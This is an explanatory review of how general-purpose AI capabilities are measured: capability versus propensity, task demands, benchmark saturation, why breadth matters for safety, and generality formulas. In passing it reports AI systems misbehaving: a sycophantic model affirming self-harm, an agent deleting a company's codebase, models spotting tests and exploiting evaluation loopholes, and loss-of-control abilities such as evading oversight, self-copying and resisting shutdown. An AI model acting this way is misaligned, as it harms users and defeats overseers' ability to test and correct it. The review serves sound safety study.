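# Why AI Capabilities Are Measured Across Many Situations: The Safety Reasons and the Use in Deployment Decisions

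## What it means to measure a general-purpose AI system

A general-purpose AI system is one that people can use for many kinds of task without rebuilding it for each. Most current examples are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, write software or summarise a contract. The system also includes whatever surrounds the model, such as its standing instructions, tools and the databases it can search. To measure a system, researchers run it on a set of tasks, score the results and infer from the scores what it could do on other tasks. Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) that developers and regulators use these measurements to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. Organisations also use them to find out which of their jobs a system could automate.

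A chess program only handles chess positions, so a tester who plays it against strong opponents sees more or less what its users will see. Testers can't do this for a general-purpose AI system, because its users may ask for anything. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, treat the space of possible tasks as effectively infinite, so that even millions of examples cover roughly none of it. Most of what a deployed system does is therefore untested, and its safety depends partly on how well the test results predict its behavior on other tasks.

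### Performance, capability, propensity and generality

People in the field use these four words loosely, which causes much confusion. A learner driver can illustrate all four.

*Performance* is the score a system gets on a given set of test items. In a driving test, for example, the learner might make three minor faults in forty minutes, on one route, on a dry morning. That score depends on the route as well as on the learner.

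*Capability* is what a system can reliably do when someone sets it to the task. A driving examiner, for example, wants to know whether a learner can drive, including on motorways at night and in towns the learner has never visited. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as a latent property, meaning one that researchers cannot observe directly. They infer it from a record of successes and failures, then use it to explain and predict further ones.

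*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A driver may be able to keep to the speed limit and still break it every day. Grey and Segerie give the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but does not do so unprompted. Measuring only its coding skill or only its unprompted behavior would miss the other. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It can find the best allocation when age and gender play no part, but gets it wrong when they do.

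A propensity also differs from a capability in that it can be too strong as well as too weak, whereas in the standard models more capability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system picks the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one picks the certain $10, so both choose badly even if they can calculate the averages.

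A single score can easily mix up capability and propensity. Grey and Segerie point out that a truthfulness test measures a mixture of knowing the facts and being disposed to report them honestly. If a new model scores higher than the old one, it may be more honest, or it may just know more.

*Generality* is how evenly a system's capability covers different kinds of task up to a given difficulty. Researchers have formulas for measuring it separately from capability. A rally champion who has never reversed a trailer is more capable at one kind of driving but less general than a farmhand who drives a car, a tractor and a lorry competently but none of them brilliantly. Human drivers are a slightly misleading guide to AI systems, because human skills tend to come in familiar bundles. An employer who hires a mathematician does not check whether they can do basic arithmetic. *General Scales Unlock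 AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) described language models that could solve very hard college-level mathematics and still get some basic arithmetic wrong.

### Why an average score is not a capability

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a high jumper. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear any bar up to two metres, and reliably none above it, can predict success at 1.80 metres and failure at three metres without having watched the athlete attempt either. Knowing only that the athlete has cleared 85% of past attempts is almost useless for predicting the next jump. That percentage depends on how high the bar was, and an athlete who trains over low bars will have a high one.

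A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, usually yields a percentage. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. That average can't be used to work out the model's chances on one very easy or one very hard problem from the set. It is also a poor guide to the model's average on other mathematics benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research for a wider audience, reports that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one. The model's capability is the same on both tests, which differ only in difficulty.

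Test scores can also overstate or understate what a system can do. Grey and Segerie describe how GPT-4 handled the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It could solve ciphers with shifts of 3 or 5, which are common in online examples, but tended to fail with uncommon shifts such as 67. A test that used only common shifts would have overstated its general skill at solving these ciphers. GPT-4 is an old model, and Grey and Segerie expected later systems to overcome this failure, but such a test would still be flawed. Testers understate a model's abilities when they run it without the tools that real users would give it.

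*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses two concepts from research on human testing to describe how machine learning tests can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that a test misses part of the ability it is meant to measure. Construct irrelevance means that something other than that ability raises or lowers the score, and it is harder to detect.

Prunty and colleagues call their own analogy simplistic. It assumes that an athlete who clears a bar today will clear the same bar tomorrow, but AI systems are less consistent. *Position* (2025), which calls for an explicit theory of capability behind every evaluation, points out that these systems are markedly sensitive to small changes in the input, including changes that nobody designed to make them fail. The analogy also has only one bar, while most tasks require several abilities at once.

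### Demands and profiles

To apply the high-jump idea to an AI system, researchers need to know how high the bar is for each task. This height is the *task demand*, the level of a particular ability that the task requires. Zhou and colleagues grade it from 0, where the task does not need the ability, to 5 and above. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. Answering correctly might demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

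*Difficulty* is a looser word that covers anything that makes failure more likely. Ten easy additions, with credit only if all ten are right, are more difficult than a single addition, but they demand no more arithmetic ability. Similarly, a multiple-choice question is easier than an open one because a guess may succeed, even though working out the answer takes just as much ability. A benchmark designer can therefore make a test harder without testing anything new, and Zhou and colleagues think this happens often.

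A *capability profile* is a set of estimated levels, one for each ability, describing one system. A *demand profile* is the corresponding set for one task or benchmark. Zhou and colleagues give a miniature case with four abilities, to which the table adds letters:

| Ability | Level the system has | Level the task requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

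The forecast is that the system will fail, and the comparison also shows why: the system is two levels short on ability B. Averaging the four abilities would have hidden this shortfall, because the system's levels add up to 9 and the task's to only 5.

The forecast assumes that the surplus on C cannot make up for the shortfall on B, which is true of some tasks but not others. Prunty and colleagues observe that careful planning can compensate for a poor memory for future errands, but excellent spatial reasoning will not enable someone to drive if they have never learned the movements. The forecast also depends on what "level" means. Zhou and colleagues set a system's level at the demand where it has an even chance of success, so a system at level 4 on some ability would fail about half the tasks that demand level 4, which most people would not call reliable.

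### What counts as a general setting

The claim that a system is capable "in general settings" can mean several things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

Measuring a general-purpose AI system most often means testing it in many task domains, such as law, medicine and programming. But a wide range of subjects does not guarantee a wide range of difficulty. Prunty and colleagues assembled a varied battery of 19,535 test items from 22 existing benchmarks. Every item required language ability, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2 on a scale that runs to 5. No item required any ability at level 5. A system could do very well on the whole battery, and its users would still know little about how it would handle the hardest work.

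A task is *out-of-distribution* when it differs in kind from the tasks researchers used to build their measurement. Workplace tasks tend to be more complex and variable than test items, and Prunty and colleagues think a deployed system is highly likely to meet combinations of demands that no test included.

What a system can do also depends on the real conditions of use, which Carro and colleagues call the operational context: how the user gets access to the system, its settings, its tools and how much computation it may use on an answer. A model with a web browser and plenty of computation can do things that the bare model cannot, so a test result from one set-up is weak evidence about the same model in another.

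### How quickly tests wear out

Even a long list of fixed tests would have gaps, and it would also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models from one another. It compared the scores of the top five models on each benchmark to see whether the spread was larger than chance variation would produce, and found high or very high saturation on 29 of the 60. The share was already 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old, compared with 54.5% among those more than five years old. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle whether it helps.

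The count of 29 depends partly on how the researchers accounted for benchmark size. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had about 100, which makes real differences between models harder to distinguish from noise. When they used the full number of questions instead, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same saturation band, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. A saturated benchmark also isn't necessarily solved. The leading models may have mastered the task, they may have similar, mediocre scores, or the test may be too coarse to detect differences that matter in use.

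Experts have also misjudged how long a test would stay difficult for AI. Late in 2024 a group of mathematicians produced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, expected them to resist AI "for several years at least". The best models then solved fewer than 2% of them. A couple of months later, as Grey and Segerie recount, OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%. A regulator who names benchmarks in a rule should expect some of them to stop distinguishing between leading systems within a couple of years. Demand scales are appealing in large part because researchers can extend them upwards as systems improve.

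### From a concern to a decision

The safety argument for measuring capability has four steps: concern, measurement, prediction and decision. The concern may be that a weak system will fail at something people rely on it for, or that a strong one will help somebody do serious damage. Measurement turns test results into an estimate of what the system can do, and prediction applies that estimate to untested situations. The decision settles what the system may do, and for whom. A failure at any step undermines the later ones, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a developer can predict a system's error rate correctly and still have to decide how many errors are too many.

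Deployment also involves a range of choices, though public argument often treats it as a yes or no. Prunty and colleagues start with an organisation that has to decide which tasks to automate, which to leave to people and which to share between the two. Sharing can mean that a person checks every output, or only the outputs on the kinds of task where the system is likely to fail. A developer can also release a system to a few vetted customers first, or withhold some of its tools. Most of these intermediate arrangements depend on knowing where the system will fail. Prunty and colleagues therefore consider a weaker system whose failures follow identifiable task demands to be more deployable than a higher-scoring one with erratic failures. An organisation can send the weaker system's risky tasks to a person, but if failures are erratic it must either check everything, which uses up most of the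 time saved, or accept a risk of unknown size.

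## Why the breadth of a system's abilities matters for safety

A machine translation system does one job, while a versatile household assistant may take on more of its owner's daily tasks every year. José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used this contrast to introduce CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. The two researchers wanted to know whether more general systems also bring more risks and more unknowns than the specialised ones people are used to. They split the problem into three research questions:

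1. Should researchers define generality by tasks, by goals or by dominance, and how does it relate to capability, to computing resources and to risk?
2. Which trade-offs are safe between a general system of limited capability and a more capable but less general one, and how do they affect the efficiency and risks of automation?
3. Can researchers think of progress as growth in breadth instead of a single explosion in performance, and would that help them find safer routes to powerful systems?

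The case that breadth brings risk rests on five separate arguments, and some of them hold up much better than others.

### More uses than anyone can test

Testers see a tiny sample of what users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A system that passed all its tests may therefore still cause harm once people use it.

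Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer to one query in 100,000, at random. The chance of at least one such answer in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. In a test of 1,000 queries, the chance is about 1%, so the testers will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Over a million queries, the chance is more than 99.99%.

This calculation also applies to narrow systems, such as a translation service with a billion requests a day, but a broader system has to handle more varied requests. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a "menu" system, which handles several tasks from a fixed list, from a "general" system, which has no fixed list. Testers can check each task on a menu system's list, but they have to guess what a general system will be asked to do, and they sometimes guess wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations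 reportedly missed how readily its model GPT-4o agreed with users, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behavior in some of them, including self-harm. This case is described in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the volume problem. They send each test query to the model many times and record *p*, the share of answers that show the unwanted behavior. Many queries that look harmless after one try have a small but nonzero *p*. They convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten worst queries and extend it to estimate the highest *p* in a far larger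 set.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their set-ups for forecasting the worst query, 72% came that close. The average error across those set-ups was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts that missed must have missed badly. 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction because it gives developers false confidence.

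The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. So a developer can use it to estimate what 90,000 attempts to get a chlorine gas recipe might produce, but not what will happen when users find a new use for the model.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that people commonly ask chatbots for facts, summaries and ideas, and testers can sample such requests quite well. The coverage argument is therefore fairly weak for everyday errors in common uses. It is much stronger where a single failure would be serious, because rare requests then matter as much as common ones.

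### Abilities that serve more than one purpose

Finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards either repairing it or breaking into it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new AI models raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They also report that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own.

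In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) centered their case for testing on the fact that a general-purpose model trained for useful work also acquires abilities that its developer neither sought nor foresaw. Some of these abilities are useful for doing harm. A person may misuse them, or the model may apply them harmfully without being asked if training has left it with tendencies its developers did not intend, a failure that researchers call misalignment.

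The draft EU AI Act of the time listed certain applications as high-risk. Shevlane and colleagues argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could pose risks even in a field that seems harmless. If so, regulators can't judge a product by its stated purpose alone. A homework helper, for example, might run on a model that can also write attack code.

Narrow systems also do harm, so narrowness is not proof of safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that focuses on general-purpose AI, accepts that narrow AI can also be highly relevant to safety. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, mention mistakes by badly validated systems and the misuse of research. But the transfer argument still holds, because the developer of a narrow tool can list most of the ways to misuse it before releasing it, while the list for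 a broad model has no clear end and grows whenever the model gains an ability.

A more serious weakness is that skills do not always transfer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is a conceptual analysis of possible routes to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a task can be new to the user and still closely resemble the model's training material. Success on it is then weak evidence of how the model will handle harder or less familiar cases. They add that the same extra ability might improve error detection in one deployment and support harmful use in another. Testers have to test attacks on networks directly to find out whether a model's coding skill makes it good at them.

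### Harms that need several abilities at once

Large-scale harm is hard to cause. Shevlane and colleagues point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it, and they expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities together. On this view, a gap in a system's abilities helps protect against such harm. A narrow system has many gaps, and each new ability may close one.

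A gap in a system's abilities could greatly reduce its chance of completing a harmful project. Suppose a project has five necessary steps, success at each is independent of the others, and no second tries are allowed. A system with a 90% chance of success at each step completes the project 59% of the time. If its chance at one step is instead 10%, the figure drops to under 7%.

Loss of control is the clearest case of a harm with several ingredients. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. They list the abilities that could contribute:

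- acting and planning autonomously
- evading oversight
- persuading people
- earning or seizing money and computing power
- carrying out cyberattacks
- doing AI research and development

Researchers have begun to test for some of the components of a loss of control, such as whether a system can copy itself to another machine or will resist shutdown. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues treat the results as early evidence about those components, and do not regard current systems as capable of causing a full loss of control.

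But Shevlane and colleagues note that a user may supply a capability the system lacks, or get it from hired workers or another AI system. A chemist who can't plan a project and a model that can't do laboratory work might manage together what neither could alone. People can also split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. Safety then depends on the combined abilities of the system and whoever is working with it, which are much harder to measure than the system's own.

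Sienicki and Sienicki also object that not every harmful outcome requires broad excellence. One narrow ability can be enough if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision, and so can several moderate abilities in a suitable workflow. Narrow skills have already caused serious harm. Turning an ordinary photograph into a sexually explicit one takes no planning, persuasion or scientific knowledge, yet Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a Unicef estimate that, in the past year, 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that their images had been manipulated in this way.

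The combination argument is therefore a good one about long, difficult projects, but not about harm in general. It is also a reason to measure each ability separately. If a system lacks only one of the abilities such a project needs, a single upgrade or a knowledgeable user may supply it, and an average score would not reveal this.

### Predicting a system that outperforms its overseers

Anyone who could predict every move of a chess champion could play as well as the champion. Burden and Hernández-Orallo apply the same reasoning to AI. Overseers cannot completely predict what a system will do in a domain where it is more capable than they are, because if they could, they would be just as capable. Researchers call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

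The chess example also shows a limit to this argument. A weak player can't predict the champion's moves but can predict with great confidence that the champion will win. Overseers may similarly be able to predict a system's results but not its methods. This is only partly reassuring, because harm often comes from the methods. Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out that as capability increases, it gets harder to identify which situations a system will pass through on the way to its goal and what side effects it will cause.

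Breadth makes the unpredictability of a highly capable system a bigger problem because it increases the number of fields in which the system can surprise people. A chess program that beats every human is unpredictable only at chess. Few overseers could check expert-level work in all of law, virology and network security.

However, greater generality could also make a system easier to predict. If two systems have the same overall capability, the more general one handles nearly every easy request and fails nearly every hard one. Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe such a system as "more expectable" once its overseers know how difficult the task is. Its owner can then simply send hard requests to a person. Even a modest set of tests would help predict how the system handles untested requests, which would ease the coverage problem.

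Burden and Hernández-Orallo do not conclude that generality is safe, because they think safety guarantees take longer to build for a system that is good at many kinds of task. If overall capability stays the same, a system whose ability is spread more evenly across tasks must also do worse on the hardest ones, where mistakes may be most dangerous.

The bigger difficulty is that today's leading systems are broad but uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls their capabilities "jagged". These systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Because they will attempt almost any task, testers face the full coverage problem, and the systems' failures are too irregular for the simple rule to work. The benefit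 of generality is real in principle, but only for a kind of system that developers have not yet built.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded that computer scientists could not guarantee that a given general-purpose system would not behave in a particular way. Two years later, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still judged that current tests generally cannot rule out a particular harmful capability or behavior.

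### Strength in one area, failure in another

According to the incompetence argument, people will trust a system in its weak areas because they have seen it do well in its strong ones, and some of the resulting mistakes will go unnoticed and cause harm.

The evidence that systems are uneven is good. Besides the jagged results, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks at which they are reliable. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. But the claim about trust is about how people behave, so testing a system on its own can't confirm it. How far it holds probably varies a lot between, say, a radiologist with twenty years of experience and a teenager asking for medical advice.

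Wide use makes such mistakes more harmful. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. A blind spot in a widely used model may appear in every product that runs on it, whereas a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about deployments that share a model, and add that the consequences depend on each deployment's safeguards.

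Burden and Hernández-Orallo also regard very incompetent systems as dangerous, because they fail at their tasks, but describe the danger as a "known unknown". That seems right for a bad spam filter, whose owner soon learns not to rely on it, but less so for a general-purpose assistant. Its user may get months of good answers before asking for something it does badly, and may be in the middle of something important when that happens.

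This problem comes from uneven abilities, so more breadth does not always make it worse. If a system were as good at counting objects as it is at chemistry, people's assumptions about it would be correct. A developer could reduce the danger by filling the gaps or by telling users where they are.

Shevlane and colleagues left incompetence out of their 2023 proposal. They considered it important, but thought that existing tests of accuracy and robustness "on the relevant task" would be most useful for assessing it. This works when someone knows the relevant task. Users decide which tasks a general-purpose system performs, often after release, so a developer who wants to prevent ordinary failures has the same coverage problem as one who wants to prevent catastrophes.

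### What a system can reach and how freely it can act

All five arguments concern what a system is able to do. Whether it does any damage also depends on what people have connected it to and how closely they supervise it. In their 2019 survey Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list many safety-relevant characteristics that have little to do with skill. For example:

- Does the system run for long periods without a reset? If so, it has more time to drift away from its design.
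- Can an operator interrupt it, modify it or change its goals?
- Can it alter its own inputs and outputs?
- Does it have a robotic hand, or access to a car's steering?
- Do people rely on it to prevent harm, as they might in an energy grid? If so, they need a fail-safe and a backup.

The survey has the opposite gap from a capability test. Its conclusion concedes that it does not fully consider performance, autonomy and generality.

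Sienicki and Sienicki observe that two copies of the same model can pose quite different risks if one is isolated in a test environment and the other can use tools and contribute to important decisions. An agent with read-only access to a database can't modify it directly, however skilled the agent is. But the agent may still cause harm if people act on what it writes or pass its output to a system with wider permissions.

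Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues use a scheme from *Keep The Future Human* with three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at the task). They expect risk to generally rise with each property, and describe AGI as the combination of all three.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Their assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
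| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | Easy to control |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low | Easy to control |
| Future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver | High | Low | High | Negligible risk of loss of control |
| AGI | High | High | High | Hardest to align or control |

A self-driving car is highly capable and acts with no human at the wheel, but it can only drive, so it could not, for example, persuade an engineer to leave it switched on. In terms of the combination argument, it lacks only generality.

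The scheme is about keeping control of a system and does not rank all risks. The same car, for example, could still kill a pedestrian. The scheme also doesn't cover misuse very well, because a malicious user can supply the autonomy that a system lacks. It has no scales or thresholds. It records the judgment of a large group of experts, and nobody has yet measured how much risk each property adds.

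One possible answer to the project's question about trade-offs is to limit whichever property the job doesn't need, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give ways to limit both autonomy and intelligence. Developers can limit autonomy by "sandboxing" an agent, which restricts the ways it can affect the outside world. Such limits are needed because agents have already caused serious damage. In July 2025, one deleted a software company's entire codebase. Developers or users can limit intelligence by giving simple requests to a weaker system, since many everyday uses don't need the best one available.

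Limiting generality is harder. The main technique, machine unlearning, suppresses a model's capabilities in one high-risk area, such as knowledge of biohazards. Current methods also sacrifice some legitimate uses and are fragile, especially in models that anyone can download and retrain. The best methods for making unlearning resist tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of retraining meant to undo it. In one experiment, filtering dangerous text out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as techniques applied after training did. A model that has lost its knowledge of biohazards is still very general, and unlearning protects people only from harms that require the ability it removes.

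### How testing for extreme risks became normal practice

When Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal in 2023, very few evaluations were designed to detect extreme risks. The proposal defined these as risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or of comparable disruption to the social and political order. The co-authors included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose own models would have to undergo the tests.

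"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that developers find out whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it has the propensity to do so. It lists nine capabilities to test, including cyber-offense, deception, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and building other AI systems. Under the cautious rule it suggests for using the results, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. To deploy such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it would behave as intended.

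The proposal covers the whole life of a model. Before a major training run, the developer tests smaller models for early warnings. It repeats the tests regularly during the run, and if the results are worrying enough, it should delay or pause training. Outside researchers and auditors also examine the model. The developer then releases it gradually, widening access as evidence of safety accumulates.

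This plan is in some tension with the reasons for it, because if general-purpose models acquire abilities that nobody anticipated, a list of nine anticipated abilities will miss some. Shevlane and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive, and they deliberately left out generally useful skills such as understanding text, although they acknowledged that these could also matter for extreme risks. Testing for dangerous capabilities is therefore narrower than measuring capabilities broadly and can't replace that broader measurement.

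Much of the proposal has since become normal practice. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe capability evaluations as almost universal, though their rigor varies greatly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of the practices legal requirements.

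Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with developing biological weapons. Acting without proof of danger was sensible because tests are better at finding a capability than at proving its absence. As Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues explain, the worst behavior that testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do.

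Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

For these reasons, safety depends a lot on what developers notice after release. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation to continue then, because users find new applications that nobody thought to test, and they asked developers to monitor use and design new tests around what they saw. Useful signs can appear early. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussions of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on the phenomenon.

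## Capability and generality as two separate quantities

The argument that a more general system is easier to predict only works if researchers can measure generality separately from capability. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to calculate both from one set of test results. The method works for a single system, whereas psychologists usually study general intelligence through correlations across many test-takers, which describe the group but can't show how general any one member is.

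### From test results to a curve

An *agent characteristic curve* is a plot of a system's success rate against task difficulty. Drawing one takes three steps:

1. Choose a difficulty scale and give every task a number on it. The number may come from the task itself, such as the size of a maze, or from how often other test-takers fail.
2. Group the tasks by difficulty.
3. Plot the success rate for each group, with difficulty along the bottom and success up the side.

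Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show why the difficulty scale matters with an invented test of 24 items, divided into six tasks of four items each. Two systems each get 62.5% of the items right. The first fails two tasks completely, while the second scores something on every task. The researchers still count the first as more general, because the tasks it fails are hard ones and it is consistently good on easy items. The second is equally patchy at every difficulty and always fails in one subject.

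### The formulas

Write ψ(h) for the success rate at difficulty h. *Capability*, written Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Capability is measured in the same units as difficulty, just as a high jumper's ability is measured by the height of the bar they can clear. Unlike an average score, it doesn't fall when a tester adds impossible tasks. In an example from Burden and Hernández-Orallo, a simple learning program has an average score of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. Adding a thousand tasks that the program could never solve would push its average towards zero but leave its capability at 3.32.

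The next quantity is the *expected difficulty*, H. It is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, with every difficulty level counted equally:

H = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh

*Spread* (S) and *generality* (Γ) follow from these two:

S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))  and  Γ = 1/S

The formula is easiest to understand for a system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it. Its successes are spread evenly between zero and that difficulty, so H is half of Ψ and the spread is zero. If the system loses some success on easy tasks and gains the same amount on harder ones, H and the spread both rise.

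Three imaginary systems attempt tasks rated from 0 to 10 in difficulty. "Cutoff" solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. "Half-and-half" succeeds half the time at every difficulty. "Backwards" fails every task up to difficulty 5 and solves every task above it.

| System | Capability Ψ | Expected difficulty H | Spread S | Generality Γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2.5 | √(5 × (5 − 5)) = 0 | Unlimited |
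| Half-and-half | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 5 | √(5 × (10 − 5)) = 5 | 0.2 |
| Backwards | 5 × 1 = 5 | 7.5 | √(5 × (15 − 5)) ≈ 7.1 | About 0.14 |

All three have a capability of 5, and Backwards has the lowest generality possible for that capability on this scale. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised generality that runs from −1 to +1. Cutoff scores +1, Half-and-half 0 and Backwards −1.

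Generality alone is not enough to describe a system. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which used an earlier formula, gives the example of one system that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and another that is perfect up to difficulty 2. Both have unlimited generality, although the first is more capable.

Other researchers define generality differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites a definition of it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. With a target of 90%, Cutoff reaches the target on half the tasks and Half-and-half on none. With a target of 50%, Half-and-half reaches it on all of them and becomes the more general system.

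Even papers that use the same curve can use different formulas for spread. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) presents its formula as following the 2021 one, but calculates spread as a kind of variance around the expected difficulty. This gives Cutoff, which solves only easy tasks, a spread of about 3.2 instead of zero, the same as Backwards, which solves only hard tasks. A measure that gives these two systems the same generality would be of little use to someone deciding which tasks to hand over.

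### Why equal averages can lead to different decisions

Suppose a test has the same number of tasks at every difficulty, so that Cutoff and Half-and-half both score 50%. A company choosing between them has a different mix of tasks from the test. Cutoff will get all of the company's tasks right if they are all below difficulty 5, and none right if they are all above 5. Half-and-half will get half of them right in either case.

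Cutoff is also easier to supervise than Half-and-half. Staff who can judge difficulty in advance can keep the tasks above difficulty 5 for themselves, but they can't use difficulty to decide which tasks to give Half-and-half.

Half-and-half is still the better choice for some jobs. A programmer who wants suggestions for fixing difficult bugs, and has automatic tests that reject bad fixes before they do any harm, would get a working fix half the time from Half-and-half and never from Cutoff. High generality is most valuable where mistakes are harmful or hard to spot.

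Two different versions of Half-and-half could also have the same curve. One might solve every algebra problem and no geometry problem. The other might succeed or fail at random, even when given the same problem twice. Only the first version's owner can avoid failures by sorting the work by subject.

Running each task several times would distinguish them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency this way. For each task, researchers take the share of successful runs, p, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. The specialist's p is always 0 or 1, so its consistency is 1. The random version's p is one half, apart from sampling error, so its consistency is close to 0.

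Even unlimited generality applies only to the kinds of task in the test. Burden and Hernández-Orallo accept that their version of generality does not capture performance across very different areas. A chess program could have a perfect step-shaped curve on chess problems and do nothing else. A generality score therefore can't show that a system is general in the everyday sense unless the test was broad.

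### Tests on people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their formulas to thirteen sets of results, some new and some from earlier experiments. The table shows six. The last column shows how closely generality rises with capability across the subjects, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to +1.

| Test | Subjects | Average normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
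| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting dots in mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Completing series of letters | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques and six types of neural network | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference score | 0.83 | −0.17 |

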